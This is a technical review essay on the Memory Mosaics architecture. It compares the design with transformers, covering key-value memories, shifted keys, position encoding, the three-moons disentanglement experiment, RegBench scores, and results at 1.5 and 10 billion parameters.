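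Later work confirms that some keys respond to recognizable patterns, but finds fewer of them. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, sampled 50 key-value pairs from a middle layer of Google's Gemma-2-2B. An annotator who did not know each item's source found a clear pattern in 14 and none in the other 36. A sparse autoencoder, an extra network trained to break a layer's activity into more understandable parts, did hardly better, with 15 out of 50. The students in the earlier study could report a pattern shared by as few as three of 25 passages, which probably explains much of the difference between the two studies.

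Other researchers made the stronger claim that these pairs store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call this "at best, an oversimplification". The claim rests on experiments in which editing a few weights or activations makes a model state a different fact. Niu and colleagues found that these edits do not carry over to related or reworded questions, as a change in knowledge should. A model edited to name Rome as the capital of Canada should also name Canada as the country whose capital is Rome, but the edits failed this kind of test, and they failed when a synonym replaced a word in the question. The same methods traced the difference between "this" and "these" to just two neurons in the language model BERT, so finding a few responsible neurons does not indicate factual knowledge. Niu and colleagues conclude that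 feed-forward layers store patterns of word use.

### Adding memories while keeping attention

A designer can also add explicit memories to a transformer without changing its attention. In *Memory Layers at Scale*, Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024) replaced up to three feed-forward layers with memory layers that share one large trained memory. For each token, the model retrieves only the best-matching key-value pairs, so a larger memory adds many weights but little computation.

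Searching millions of keys one by one would be slow, so Berges and colleagues use a shortcut that Guillaume Lample and colleagues introduced in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (2019). Each key consists of two halves, and every first half is paired with every second half. With 1,024 of each, the memory has about a million keys, but the search compares the query with only 2,048 half-keys. It then combines the best-matching first halves with the best-matching second halves.

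The memory helped most with factual questions. The table gives scores on two question-answering tests for a transformer with 1.3 billion parameters, two versions with added memory, and two models for comparison. A mixture of experts adds weights by giving a layer several feed-forward networks, and it uses only some of them for each token.

| Model | Total parameters | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
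| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 |
| Mixture of experts | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 |
| With 1 million memory pairs | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 |
| With 64 million memory pairs | 139 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 25.1 | 64.0 |

The largest version came close to Llama 2 7B on TriviaQA, although Llama 2 was trained on twice as many tokens with ten times the computation. With an 8-billion-parameter base model, the gains were smaller but still clear, with the TriviaQA score rising from 63.6 to 68.2. Replacing six feed-forward layers instead of three cancelled the benefit of sharing the memory, so Berges and colleagues conclude that a model needs both feed-forward and memory layers.

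This is good evidence that transformers benefit from more persistent memory, but it provides little evidence about contextual memory, which is where Memory Mosaics differ from the transformer. Memory Mosaics v2 does the opposite, replacing attention and keeping an ordinary feed-forward layer.

### Looking ahead is the same as shifting the keys

Zhang and colleagues stress one difference from attention above the rest, which is that a stored value depends on the next input. A transformer can obtain the same effect by shifting its keys. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *KV Shifting Attention Enhances Language Modeling*, mix each token's key and value with those of the token before it:

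$$\hat k_i=a_1k_i+a_2k_{i-1},\qquad \hat v_i=b_1v_i+b_2v_{i-1}$$

The four numbers are learned separately for each head. With $a_1=0$ and $a_2=1$, the pair stored at "Matata" has the key of "Hakuna" and the value of "Matata". A memory unit stores the same pair at the same step, because the value that goes with a key is only available one step later. Setting $b_1=1-\gamma$ and $b_2=\gamma$ also reproduces the unit's mixture of two neighbouring inputs. Apart from averaging and normalization, the two memories then differ only by one extra pair with an empty key at the start of the text. The forward-looking value is therefore a different way of numbering the pairs, which can be reproduced in attention with four extra parameters per head.

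A memory unit uses the current key as its query, so its output estimates the value that belongs to that key. An attention head with only the shift still computes its query with a separate matrix, so its output need not estimate anything in particular. The explicit target that Zhang and colleagues count as a source of transparency therefore requires both the shift and the use of the key as the query.

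In a transformer, the shift improved induction, as expected. Xu, Cheng and colleagues generated random sequences from 8,000 tokens in which each token always had the same successor within a sequence. A standard one-layer model struggled, while a one-layer model with the shift learned the task perfectly, and much faster than a standard two-layer model. The shift made no difference in memorizing fixed three-token sequences, which does not require induction. Xu, Cheng and colleagues also trained language models with up to 19 billion parameters and report better performance or faster learning than with standard attention.

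They suggest that the shift saves width as well as depth. In a standard transformer, the vector at "Matata" has to carry a copy of "Hakuna" to the second layer, even if that copy doesn't help predict the word after "Matata". The copy takes up space the model could otherwise use. With vectors of only eight numbers, the standard two-layer model learned induction very poorly, while the one-layer model with the shift did much better.

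### Shared, normalized keys and an adjustable bandwidth

A memory unit uses the same normalized vectors as keys and queries, so a key identical to the query gets the highest possible score. This suits induction but rules out some direct matches. If the keys represent only the current token, a closing bracket matches earlier closing brackets at least as well as the opening bracket it belongs to. An ordinary attention head can match a closing bracket to an opening one directly because it has separate matrices for queries and keys. A Memory Mosaic would need earlier layers to give the two brackets similar vectors.

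Transformers with shared keys and queries already exist. The Reformer, which Nikita Kitaev, Łukasz Kaiser and Anselm Levskaya introduced in 2020, also scales its keys to length one and prevents a token from matching itself when it has others to match. Its designers wanted similar tokens to land in the same bucket of a hash table, and they found that sharing keys and queries did not reduce quality on text or images. The Reformer has several features of Memory Mosaics, but not the shifted pairs.

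Many transformers already normalize queries and keys to keep training stable. Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3, both from 2025, do this, and so did Berges and colleagues when their large memories made training unstable. These models usually rescale each component afterwards by a learned factor, so the keys can still differ somewhat in length and no single number gives the bandwidth.

The adaptive bandwidth of v2 has a close counterpart in transformers too. In 2025 Ken Nakanishi proposed Scalable-Softmax, which multiplies a transformer's attention scores by a learned constant times the logarithm of the number of tokens. Models with this change reduced their loss faster in training and retrieved information from long texts better. With its initial settings, v2 sharpens its memories more steeply than Scalable-Softmax sharpens attention. Between 64 and 8,000 stored pairs, its $\beta$ rises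 by a factor of about 4.2, while the logarithm rises by a factor of about 2.2. Training can change the exponent in v2, so the two rules may become closer.

### Position and recency

Memory Mosaics have no position encoding, and neither do some transformers. The mask that hides later tokens gives a transformer some information about position, because the first token can attend only to itself and the hundredth to a hundred tokens. In 2023 Amirhossein Kazemnejad and colleagues found that, on reasoning and arithmetic tasks, small transformers without position encoding handled longer inputs better than those with the usual encodings. The full-attention layers of Kimi K3 also work without position encoding, with help from the compressed layers around them.

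The type of encoding also matters. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) builds on the analysis by Bietti and colleagues and compares absolute encoding, which labels each token with its place in the text, with relative encoding, which depends on the distance between two tokens. As the text grew longer, accuracy fell with absolute encoding but stayed stable with relative encoding. Part of any advantage that Memory Mosaics have on long texts may therefore come from leaving out absolute encoding.

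To see the effect of this choice, Zhang and colleagues trained one-block networks and measured the attention weights from the last of 512 tokens to each earlier one, averaged over 5,000 sequences. The transformer's weights were noisy, and a large share went to the first token. The Memory Mosaic's weights were higher for the most recent tokens and almost equal for all the others.

Networks trained on 512 tokens then received a text three times as long. The Memory Mosaic's attention weights stayed mostly flat. It was compared with transformers using two relative position encodings, RoPE and ALiBi. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, and its attention pattern broke down beyond the training length. ALiBi subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so the weights on distant tokens shrank towards zero.

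The leaky average accounts for the peak at recent tokens. Keys from neighbouring moments overlap because they average many of the same inputs. If successive inputs were unrelated vectors of equal length, two keys $s$ steps apart would have a dot product of $\lambda^s$. At $\beta=10$, and for three of the fading rates in the trained network, a key would then have the following weight relative to an unrelated one:

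| Steps back | λ = 0.112 | λ = 0.809 | λ = 0.986 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 3,300 | 19,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 32 | 11,000 |
| 20 | 1 | 1.2 | 1,900 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

A unit with a high $\lambda$ would favour recent tokens across a long stretch of text, and Zhang and colleagues found a wider peak in such units. Memory Mosaics therefore have a built-in bias towards recent tokens, even without position encoding. This bias fades out with distance, while ALiBi's penalty keeps growing.

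The averaging is less unusual, since many recurrent models combine neighbouring tokens with short convolutions, and the shifted keys of Xu, Cheng and colleagues combine two tokens. The leaky average reaches further back with a single parameter. Zhang and colleagues note that many ways of combining a few successive inputs worked about equally well, so the exact formula seems to matter less than having neighbouring tokens in the same stored pair.

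The flat weights confirm that distance has little effect on what the memories retrieve from far back, but not that the memories retrieve the right things. Averaged over thousands of texts, the weights would look flat whether a memory picked out one relevant token in each text or spread its weight evenly. The comparison also lacks a transformer without position encoding, whose weights might be flat too.

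### Equal losses on children's stories

Zhang and colleagues compared the two designs on BabiStories, a dataset of children's stories they generated with the open model Mixtral-8x7B. It has 2.2 million stories and about 475 million tokens, and it follows TinyStories, a dataset which showed that quite small models can write coherent text if the language is simple enough. The team trained transformers and Memory Mosaics with up to 18 blocks on the same stories in the same order.

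Shallow Memory Mosaics had a slight advantage in loss over transformers, but the losses were otherwise indistinguishable. With 18 blocks, both kinds of network also continued 24 test prompts about equally well, with a few differences. For example, one prompt had Alice take the apple from a bag that held an apple and a carrot. In the transformer's continuation she took out the carrot next, while in the Memory Mosaic's she took out another apple.

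Zhang and colleagues tuned the training settings for the transformer and reused them unchanged for the Memory Mosaics, which put the Memory Mosaics at a small disadvantage. During tuning, the validation loss of a 12-block transformer ranged from 1.494 to 1.556 across the settings where training succeeded. A poor choice of settings could therefore affect the loss more than the choice of architecture did.

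The test may also have been too easy to reveal a difference between the two designs. The networks went through the stories about 44 times, so the limited data may have constrained both equally. Xu, Cheng and colleagues report gains for much larger models, which suggests that storing neighbouring tokens together can still help a deep network when the text is more varied. Equal losses on familiar text don't show how well each network learns something new from its context.

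### Splitting the memory in two

Memory Mosaics v2 adds a split between short-term and long-term memory, and every layer has both. Transformers usually make this split between layers. Gemma 3, for example, has five layers that attend only to the latest 1,024 tokens for each layer that attends to the whole text, mainly to save computer memory.

Zhang and Bottou tested whether this split alone could explain v2's better in-context learning. They added it to their smaller transformer, which has about 1.5 billion parameters, and evaluated it on TACRED, a relation-labelling task. The split did not help, whether the labels were meaningful or arbitrary names such as "class 1". They conclude from this that Memory Mosaics v2 is a different architecture, "not simply a transformer variation".

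The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that the split alone does not give a transformer the advantage Memory Mosaics v2 has on this task. Zhang and Bottou introduced the split because the original Memory Mosaic treated near and distant tokens differently. Their transformer used RoPE, which makes attention depend on position throughout the text, so it may have lacked the difference that motivated the split. The split might still help a transformer that already had v2's other changes.

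They tried only the split because they consider other parts of v2, such as the shared key and query and the adaptive bandwidth, "not applicable to transformers". This is doubtful, because the Reformer is a transformer that shares keys and queries, and the adaptive bandwidth only multiplies the attention scores by a number that depends on how many key-value pairs there are. The first Memory Mosaics paper makes the more cautious claim that the architecture "remains very close to standard transformers".

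Part of v2's performance on long texts also comes from how Zhang and Bottou trained it. Randomly delaying the long-term memory during training doubled the smaller model's question-answering score at 32,000 tokens, but raised the score only from 43.6 to 45.0 at the training length of 4,000. This shows that the split helps with longer texts only when combined with suitable training. The random delay may not be enough in larger models. The 10-billion-parameter version, also trained with it, scored higher than the small one up to 16,000 tokens but only 26.5 at 32,000, before any training on longer texts.

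### The missing comparison

A direct test would add the seven changes to a standard transformer one at a time: shifted pairs, shared keys and queries, normalized keys, averaged keys, an adaptive bandwidth, the split memory, and the removal of position encoding. Zhang and Bottou report this test only for the split memory.

Adding the changes to a transformer one at a time would not be enough, because some of them depend on one another. Removing position encoding takes away a transformer's usual way of finding the previous token, and shifted pairs make finding it unnecessary. Either change might therefore look weak or harmful alone but be useful in combination. The test would also need to remove changes one at a time from the complete v2 model, with the number of parameters held equal, since the split adds two matrices to every block.

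This would take about fifteen training runs. At the smaller size, each run needs roughly a thirtieth of the computation used to train the large transformer, so all fifteen would need about half. If shifted pairs and the removal of position encoding accounted for most of the gain, developers could easily make those two changes to existing transformers. If the gain appeared only with all seven changes, Zhang and Bottou would have a much better case for calling v2 a different architecture.

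## Whether training divides a task into independent parts

Zhang and colleagues use predictive disentanglement to explain why a network of memories should learn well from its context. The idea is that ordinary training gives each memory unit a sub-task it can learn without the others. They demonstrate this in a network with 54 parameters, but their evidence for language is indirect.

The goal of dividing a task into independent parts predates this architecture. *Representation Learning* (2012) observes that the factors behind real-world data tend to change independently, and only a few change from one moment to the next. Yoshua Bengio added in *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) that a network that separates these factors could learn new tasks more easily, because each task may depend on only a few of them. In 2019 Bengio and colleagues proposed training networks explicitly to adapt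 quickly to new data, so that they would find the right factors. Zhang and colleagues think the usual training to predict the next step already leads networks to find them.

### Why training rewards separate memories

They illustrate the argument with astronomers who know nothing about gravity and predict the positions of three moons by looking up past observations. In their example, one moon returns to the same position every 5 days, another every 7 and the third every 9.

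One astronomer records the positions of all three moons in a single table. When today's configuration matches an earlier one, the next row gives tomorrow's. The moons' periods of 5, 7 and 9 days share no common factor, so no configuration recurs for 5 × 7 × 9 = 315 days, and the table can't predict anything until then. A second astronomer keeps a separate table for each moon. The slowest moon returns to its starting position after 9 days, and from then on all three tables give correct predictions. By then the moons have been in only 9 of their 315 possible configurations, but the second astronomer can predict what follows any of the other 306.

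To turn this into a training loss, add 1/3 each day for every moon that the astronomer cannot yet predict:

| Arrangement | Days until all three moons are predictable | Total loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One table for all three moons | 315 | 315 |
| One table for the 5-day and 7-day moons, one for the 9-day moon | 35 | 26.3 |
| Three tables | 9 | 7 |

The total loss is the area under the curve of loss against context length. It is natural to think of this area as a row of vertical strips, one for each position in the sequence, but horizontal slices add up to the same area:

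$$\sum_{T=1}^{D}L(T)=\int_0^\infty N(c)\,dc$$

Here $L(T)$ is the loss at position $T$, and $N(c)$ is the number of positions where the loss exceeds $c$. If the loss falls steadily as the context grows, $N(c)$ is the context length the network needs to bring its loss down to $c$. Minimizing the total loss therefore minimizes the context needed to predict well. With three tables, the slices are 5, 7 and 9 days long and each has height $1/3$, so the total is $(5 + 7 + 9)/3 = 7$.

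Since training also decides what each memory predicts, it should move towards a division of the task that lets the memories become accurate sooner.

### What the argument assumes

Each sequence has to be stationary, meaning that its underlying rules don't change. Kernel regression then converges to the right conditional expectation as pairs accumulate. If a moon's period changed halfway through, the old entries in its table would conflict with the new ones.

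The memories also have to work independently, which they do within a single layer, where each unit fills and reads its own memory. In a deep network, the second layer's inputs come partly from the first layer's memories, which are nearly empty early in a text and full later on. The same phrase can therefore produce different keys at different points, so the process generating the second layer's inputs may change even if the text is stationary. Zhang and colleagues expect the principle to hold in deeper layers too, but their argument doesn't account for this.

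Finally, the network must be able to recombine the outputs. For the moons, it only needs to put three predictions side by side. A language model can add scores before its final softmax. If one unit raises the scores of all verbs and another raises the scores of all cooking words, the score of "fry" rises twice. Adding scores multiplies probabilities, which is correct when the two properties are independent. It works badly for an idiom such as "kick the bucket", because separate predictions about grammar and topic would not lead to "bucket".

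### The three-moons experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the argument on two small networks. Each observation is three complex numbers of length one, whose angles give the positions of the three moons. Both networks have one layer with three 3×3 complex matrices. One matrix computes keys from the current observation, another computes values from the next observation, and the third combines the memory outputs into a prediction. A complex number has two real components, so each network has 3 × 9 × 2 = 54 parameters.

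The networks differ only in whether they store all three complex numbers in a single memory or each number in its own memory. In both, setting every matrix to the identity gives optimal predictions once the memories hold enough observations.

The bandwidth parameter $\beta$ was fixed at 50, so the joint memory can't make much use of partial matches. With identity matrices and the periods used above, a stored configuration that has two moons in the right place and the 9-day moon one place off gets less than a hundred-thousandth of the weight of a perfect match.

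Zhang and colleagues trained the network on sequences of 800 steps. They chose the ratios between the periods at random and scaled them so that every sequence contained at least three full cycles of the whole system. Three cycles of a system with periods of 5, 7 and 9 would take 945 steps, so that example only illustrates the arithmetic. They held out some sets of periods for validation. To measure the error after each step, they had the network predict the next 25 positions, feeding its own predictions back in, and averaged the results over 512 sequences with the same periods.

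The network with one memory repeated the last observation until the moons had completed a full joint cycle, and then its error dropped sharply. With three memories, the error fell in three stages, exactly when each moon completed its first orbit, and predictions were accurate as soon as the slowest moon had done so. The learned matrices showed that training had dedicated one memory to each moon.

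This is direct evidence of a division into parts, because Zhang and colleagues knew what the parts were and could read the matrices. The held-out periods also show that the network had learned a way of tracking moons in general. But training did not find the solution easily. Zhang and colleagues compare the difficulty to that of early neural networks learning XOR, a function that is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They got reliable convergence only after two adjustments:

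- They used complex matrices. A general matrix acting on the six real coordinates would have 36 parameters, while the complex version has 18 and always treats a moon's two coordinates as a pair.
- They clipped the loss, so that training did not spend its effort on the first few steps, when the memories are nearly empty and good predictions are impossible.

Fixing any one of the matrices to the identity would also have worked, but this was avoided because it would have biased the network towards the separated solution.

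In other ways, the set-up still makes the task easier to divide, because each moon has its own input coordinate and the network has exactly as many memories as there are moons. Zhang and colleagues argue that separate coordinates are not unrealistic, since objects that are far apart often occupy different pixels of an image. Features of text are harder to separate, because a single token can carry tense, number and topic at once.

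Training may have separated the moons not only because separate memories become accurate sooner, but also because each memory was too small to hold a mixture. Each of the three memories has room for only one complex number. A memory that mixed several moons would give nearly the same key to different configurations and confuse them, however long it had been collecting data.

### When data can reveal their parts

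A well-known theorem limits what any such method can achieve. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2018) that learning disentangled factors from unlabelled data is impossible without assumptions about the model and the data. A simple case shows why. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent factors that both follow the standard bell curve, and define

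$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad u_2=\frac{z_1-z_2}{\sqrt2}$$

The mixtures $u_1$ and $u_2$ are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Any data produced from the first pair could equally have come from the second, so the data don't show which pair is real. A representation that separates one pair necessarily mixes the other. The theorem extends this to any set of independent continuous factors.

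However, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), by Locatello and colleagues, notes that the theorem does not account for the structure that real data may have, and that some models may naturally learn the right factors.

Memory Mosaics use one kind of structure, the order of events in time. If a network mixes the 5-day and 7-day moons the way $u_1$ and $u_2$ mix the two factors, each mixture repeats only after 35 days. A memory for a mixture therefore needs 35 days of observations, while a memory for a single moon needs at most 7. Training rewards early accuracy, so it favours memories for single moons over memories for mixtures.

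This preference depends on the moons' periods. If both moons took 7 days, their mixtures would also repeat every 7 days, so separating them would not make early predictions more accurate. With periods of 5 and 10 days, separate tables make only the faster moon predictable sooner, by five days. The architecture therefore satisfies some of the theorem's assumptions, but the data must satisfy the rest. In 2017 Aapo Hyvärinen and Hiroshi Morioka proved that independent sources can be identified from their patterns over time if the sources behave in certain ways. Zhang and colleagues offer no comparable proof for Memory Mosaics.

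They also have a less demanding goal than Locatello and colleagues. They suggest that people regard the moons as separate objects because they can predict each one's future separately. On this view, a network can use any split that lets it learn quickly, even if the split doesn't recover the factors that produced the data. That may be enough for good predictions, but it is less helpful for interpretability, because a split that predicts well might not correspond to anything a person would recognize.

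Another theorem shows how large the benefit of separation could be. If a task consists of $T$ steps with $D$ options for each, there are $D^T$ possible tasks, or 100,000 for five steps with ten options. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that a learner can generalize to all of them after training on a number of tasks roughly proportional to $D$. The proof assumes that different options produce distinguishable data and that the learner knows how tasks break down into steps, which a Memory Mosaic would have to discover.

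### From moons to Wikipedia

Zhang and colleagues compare predicting the moons to what a chatbot does when it helps someone write a story. The user can steer the plot far from anything in the training data, and the chatbot still produces coherent text by recombining pieces from its training and the conversation. Zhang and colleagues consider this fundamentally the same as predicting moon configurations that have never occurred. But their language experiments measure only how well the whole network predicts.

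In one test, 12-block networks trained on children's stories predicted articles from the Simple English Wikipedia, which are longer and more sophisticated than the stories. The transformer's predictions stopped improving after 100 to 150 tokens. The Memory Mosaic was clearly ahead after about 50 tokens and kept improving.

Both models were still very bad at the task. Their losses stayed above 7.5, so they gave the correct next token a typical probability below 1 in 1,800. On the children's stories, a loss of about 1.5 corresponds to a probability of more than 1 in 5. Guessing at random among the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

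The Memory Mosaic's lead suggests that it makes better use of the context when the text is unfamiliar, but there are simpler explanations than a division into sub-tasks. Encyclopedia articles repeat names and technical terms that don't occur in children's stories, so a network that copies them better would improve as the article goes on. The transformer's absolute position encoding may also have tied it to the layout of its training texts. Measuring the loss separately for repeated and new words would help distinguish these explanations.

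### RegBench and its two measures

The other test uses RegBench, a set of artificial languages designed for studying in-context learning (Akyürek, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *In-Context Language Learning*). A finite automaton, a small machine with 4 to 12 states, generates each language. Each state allows one to four symbols, all equally likely, and the chosen symbol determines the next state. A model reads 10 to 20 strings from one language and has to predict how they continue. The test automata did not appear in training, so the model has to work out the rules from the strings.

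Akyürek and colleagues score predictions in two ways. Accuracy is the share of cases in which the model's most likely symbol is a legal one. Total variation distance compares the model's probabilities $p$ with the true ones $q$:

$$\mathrm{TVD}=\frac12\sum_x|p(x)-q(x)|$$

It ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap. The two measures can disagree considerably. Suppose that "a" and "b" are legal, each with probability 0.5, and "c" is not:

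| Model's probabilities | Is the top symbol legal? | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a 0.5, b 0.5 | yes | 0 |
| a 0.4, b 0.3, c 0.3 | yes | 0.3 |
| a 1.0 | yes | 0.5 |
| a 0.3, b 0.3, c 0.4 | no | 0.4 |

Memory Mosaics beat transformers and all the recurrent and convolutional models on both measures when tested on unseen languages, with training sets that spanned three orders of magnitude in size. Zhang and colleagues used the same range of model sizes and settings for Memory Mosaics as for the transformers.

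They also tested the architectures on new strings from 100 languages used in training. Here the results were mixed:

| Architecture | Accuracy | Distance (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RWKV | 0.967 | 0.183 |
| Memory Mosaic | 0.959 | 0.417 |
| Hyena | 0.953 | 0.244 |
| Mamba | 0.929 | 0.268 |
| Transformer | 0.856 | 0.308 |
| H3 | 0.794 | 0.425 |

Of the eleven architectures tested, the Memory Mosaic had the second-best accuracy but the second-worst distance. It nearly always ranked a legal symbol first but gave the symbols the wrong probabilities. It may have been overconfident. If states with one, two, three and four legal symbols were equally common, a model that always put all its probability on one legal symbol would have a distance of about 0.48. Or it may have left too much probability on illegal symbols. Either way, the result fits poorly with the idea that the units estimate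 conditional expectations well and the network combines them correctly, because such a network should also get the probabilities right.

The comparison on unseen languages may also be flawed. Zhang and colleagues say they scored only the last token of each test string, but they took the other architectures' results from Akyürek and colleagues, whose formulas average over every symbol. If both descriptions are accurate, Memory Mosaics had an advantage, because later symbols have more context before them.

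### Matching short sequences is enough

Even if the lead on RegBench is real, Akyürek and colleagues' analysis suggests a different reason for it. They examined how transformers solve the task and found heads that attend to the symbol that followed earlier occurrences of the same two symbols. These n-gram heads are induction heads that match more than one token. If the network had inferred the automaton, the heads would select places where the automaton had been in the same state, but they did not seem to do so.

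The transformer's outputs support this reading. A large transformer's predictions were closer to those of a simple model that counts which symbol followed each pair of symbols (an average distance of 0.21) than to the true language (0.36). A small network that received only such counts came closest to the transformer, at 0.16.

Memory units can match short sequences within a single layer, as designed. When Akyürek and colleagues added ready-made n-gram heads to recurrent and convolutional models, those models also improved on the artificial languages. Adding the heads to models with 340 million parameters lowered perplexity on ordinary text by up to 6.7%. Memory Mosaics would therefore probably do well on RegBench even if every unit contributed to every part of the task.

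Akyürek and colleagues found that no architecture they tried learned the task to any useful degree with one layer. If a one-layer Memory Mosaic did learn it, ready-made sequence matching would probably account for much of the advantage. Zhang and colleagues tried only two, four and eight layers, so a one-layer test would be informative.

Scores on RegBench can also improve for reasons unrelated to memories. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, a transformer that gained layers during training and one that repeatedly reused two layers both had lower distances on new languages than a standard transformer.

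The benchmark has a more basic limitation as a test of predictive disentanglement. Each language comes from a single automaton that was not built from independent parts, so researchers have no list of sub-tasks to compare with what the units do. Wikipedia articles don't come with such a list either. Zhang and Bottou's scaled-up networks also do better at learning from context, but the evaluations again measure the performance of the whole network.

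### Transformers separate parts too

Zhang and colleagues conjecture that something like predictive disentanglement also occurs in standard transformers. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, provide evidence that transformers separate independent parts. They ran five small random processes in parallel and encoded each combination of their outputs as one of 432 tokens. A token's number doesn't show that it stands for five outputs, so this test is in one respect harder than the one with the moons, whose data come in separate coordinates.

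Each process has a hidden state that a network can track with two numbers. Tracking the five processes separately takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while tracking every combination takes $3^5-1=242$. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's internal vectors. The main network's vectors had only 120 dimensions, too few to track every combination, but networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results. The directions for different processes were also nearly orthogonal.

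Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens at random. This makes the estimates of the five states depend on one another, so tracking them separately loses information. The transformers still used about 10 dimensions at first, and used more later in training if the noise was strong enough. Recurrent networks also tended to track the states separately, but less consistently.

These results make it more plausible that training on prediction leads networks to separate independent parts. They also make separation a weaker reason to prefer Memory Mosaics. The cause may be different, since Shai and colleagues attribute the effect to the dimensions it saves, not to faster learning from context. Their five processes followed the same rules in every sequence, so the transformer could learn those rules in training. In the moons experiment, the model had to learn each new set of periods from the sequence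 itself.

Separate directions in a network's vectors also don't imply that each head has its own sub-task. *Failure by Interference* (2025) examined how language models close one to four parentheses in computer code. In GPT-2 small, five heads could handle one parenthesis, and one of these also handled two. In CodeLlama, a single head handled all four cases. These sub-tasks are closely related, so sharing a head may be sensible, but the example shows that a model can work without a one-to-one match between sub-tasks and components.

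Networks can separate parts with independent memories, but some forms of composition depend on components working together. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (2024) finds that, on compositional tasks, early heads write intermediate results into a shared subspace that later heads read. Removing that subspace from the attention calculation greatly reduced accuracy. In *Dense auto-hetero associative memories applied to noisy communication channels* (2026), three Hopfield-style memories split a mixed signal into its three stored patterns because the designers coupled them to push one another towards different patterns.

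*Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* (2026) tests networks on new episodes with controlled changes to the grammar or the questions. It concludes that these networks recombine what they have learned without truly composing it, which limits how far they generalize. Zhang and colleagues describe the training of Memory Mosaics as meta-learning, so these models should be tested in the same way.

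### An experiment that would decide it

A decisive experiment needs data with known parts and a way to remove the supposed cause of separation. The moons experiment could provide both with small changes. Zhang and colleagues trained those networks on laptops, so the modified experiment would need very little computing power.

Researchers could first give every memory enough room for all three moons, so that a lack of space no longer forces a separation. They could also multiply each observation by a random invertible matrix, so that the moons no longer arrive in separate coordinates. Then they would train one set of networks on the full loss and another only on predictions made after a complete joint cycle, when a joint table works as well as three separate ones and early accuracy is no longer rewarded. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the first set should separate the moons, and the second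 should separate them much less. If both separate them equally well, something else is responsible.

A larger version could combine the hidden processes of Shai and colleagues with the changing rules of RegBench:

1. Run three small automata in parallel, with new automata for every sequence, and turn each combination of symbols into a single token. With four symbols per automaton, this gives 64 tokens.
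2. Train deep Memory Mosaics and transformers of the same size, with more units or heads than there are automata.
3. Remove one unit at a time and measure how much the predictions for each automaton suffer. *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units* (2024) takes a similar approach in simpler networks, comparing each trained part with the known source of each task.
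4. Change the rules of one automaton halfway through a sequence and record which units' errors rise. Each contextual unit has an explicit target, so this is easier to do in a Memory Mosaic than in a transformer.

If the units have divided the task, removing one unit should mostly damage the predictions for one automaton, and changing an automaton's rules should disturb only the units that track it. The task would still count as divided if several units tracked the same automaton. Once the network has learned each automaton, it should also predict combinations of states it has not seen before.

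The Memory Mosaic might instead learn new automata quickly without its units dividing the task into independent parts. Predictive disentanglement would then be the wrong explanation for its in-context learning, and the sequence matching built into its memories would be a better candidate. If transformers divided the task just as cleanly, predictive disentanglement could still be right, but it would not be a reason to replace attention.

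## Results at 1.5 and 10 billion parameters

Children's stories and artificial languages are small tests, so Zhang and Bottou trained Memory Mosaics v2 and transformers on the same ordinary text, at 1.5 and 10 billion parameters, to see whether memories keep their advantage in larger models. The two designs had about the same general knowledge, but v2 answered questions about long texts more accurately and learned more from examples in its input. The architecture's contribution to this lead is hard to tell, because the large transformer lost accuracy in a fine-tuning stage that hardly affected v2.

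### Training two pairs of models

The small models have about 1.5 billion parameters. The large v2 model has 9.9 billion, and the large transformer has 8.8 billion. Zhang and Bottou trained the small pair on 200 billion tokens and the large pair on 1 trillion, using texts of up to 4,096 tokens. They then fine-tuned all four models on texts of up to 32,768 tokens. The transformers follow the design of Meta's Llama models and use RoPE to encode position.

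The batch size, learning rates and other settings came from a search on the transformers. Zhang and Bottou reused them for v2, which might do better with settings tuned for it. The large transformer seems well trained for its budget, since it scored 61.5 on TriviaQA, close to the 64.0 that Berges and colleagues list for Llama 2 7B, which was trained on twice as many tokens. But each score comes from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

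### General knowledge

On 19 common benchmarks, the two designs had almost identical averages at both sizes. The table also shows four of the individual tests.

| Benchmark | Small transformer | Small v2 | Large transformer | Large v2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 19 | 37.8 | 38.0 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 35.2 | 34.7 | 49.0 | 48.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.0 | 3.1 | 32.4 | 27.4 |
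| HumanEval+ (programming) | 32.4 | 30.8 | 38.3 | 43.0 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 26.0 | 27.3 | 45.6 | 47.8 |

The large v2 model's 4.7-point lead on HumanEval+ amounts to only about eight of the 164 problems, and the transformer was ahead at the smaller size. The large transformer's lead in mathematics is stronger evidence of a difference, since it solved about 66 more of GSM8K's 1,319 problems than v2 did. The small models solved too few to show whether v2 is also weaker at that size. A second large run would be the obvious check.

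Zhang and Bottou expected a tie on general knowledge because both designs use the same kind of feed-forward layer, and because 13 of the 19 benchmarks barely depend on v2's long-term memory. The tie is mainly useful as a control, because it means better general knowledge can't explain v2's lead over the transformer on the other tests.

### Questions about long texts

The first of those tests consists of two question-answering tasks from RULER. Each joins unrelated articles into one long text and ends with a question about one of them, such as "What religion were the Normans?" Longer versions add more articles that don't contain the answer.

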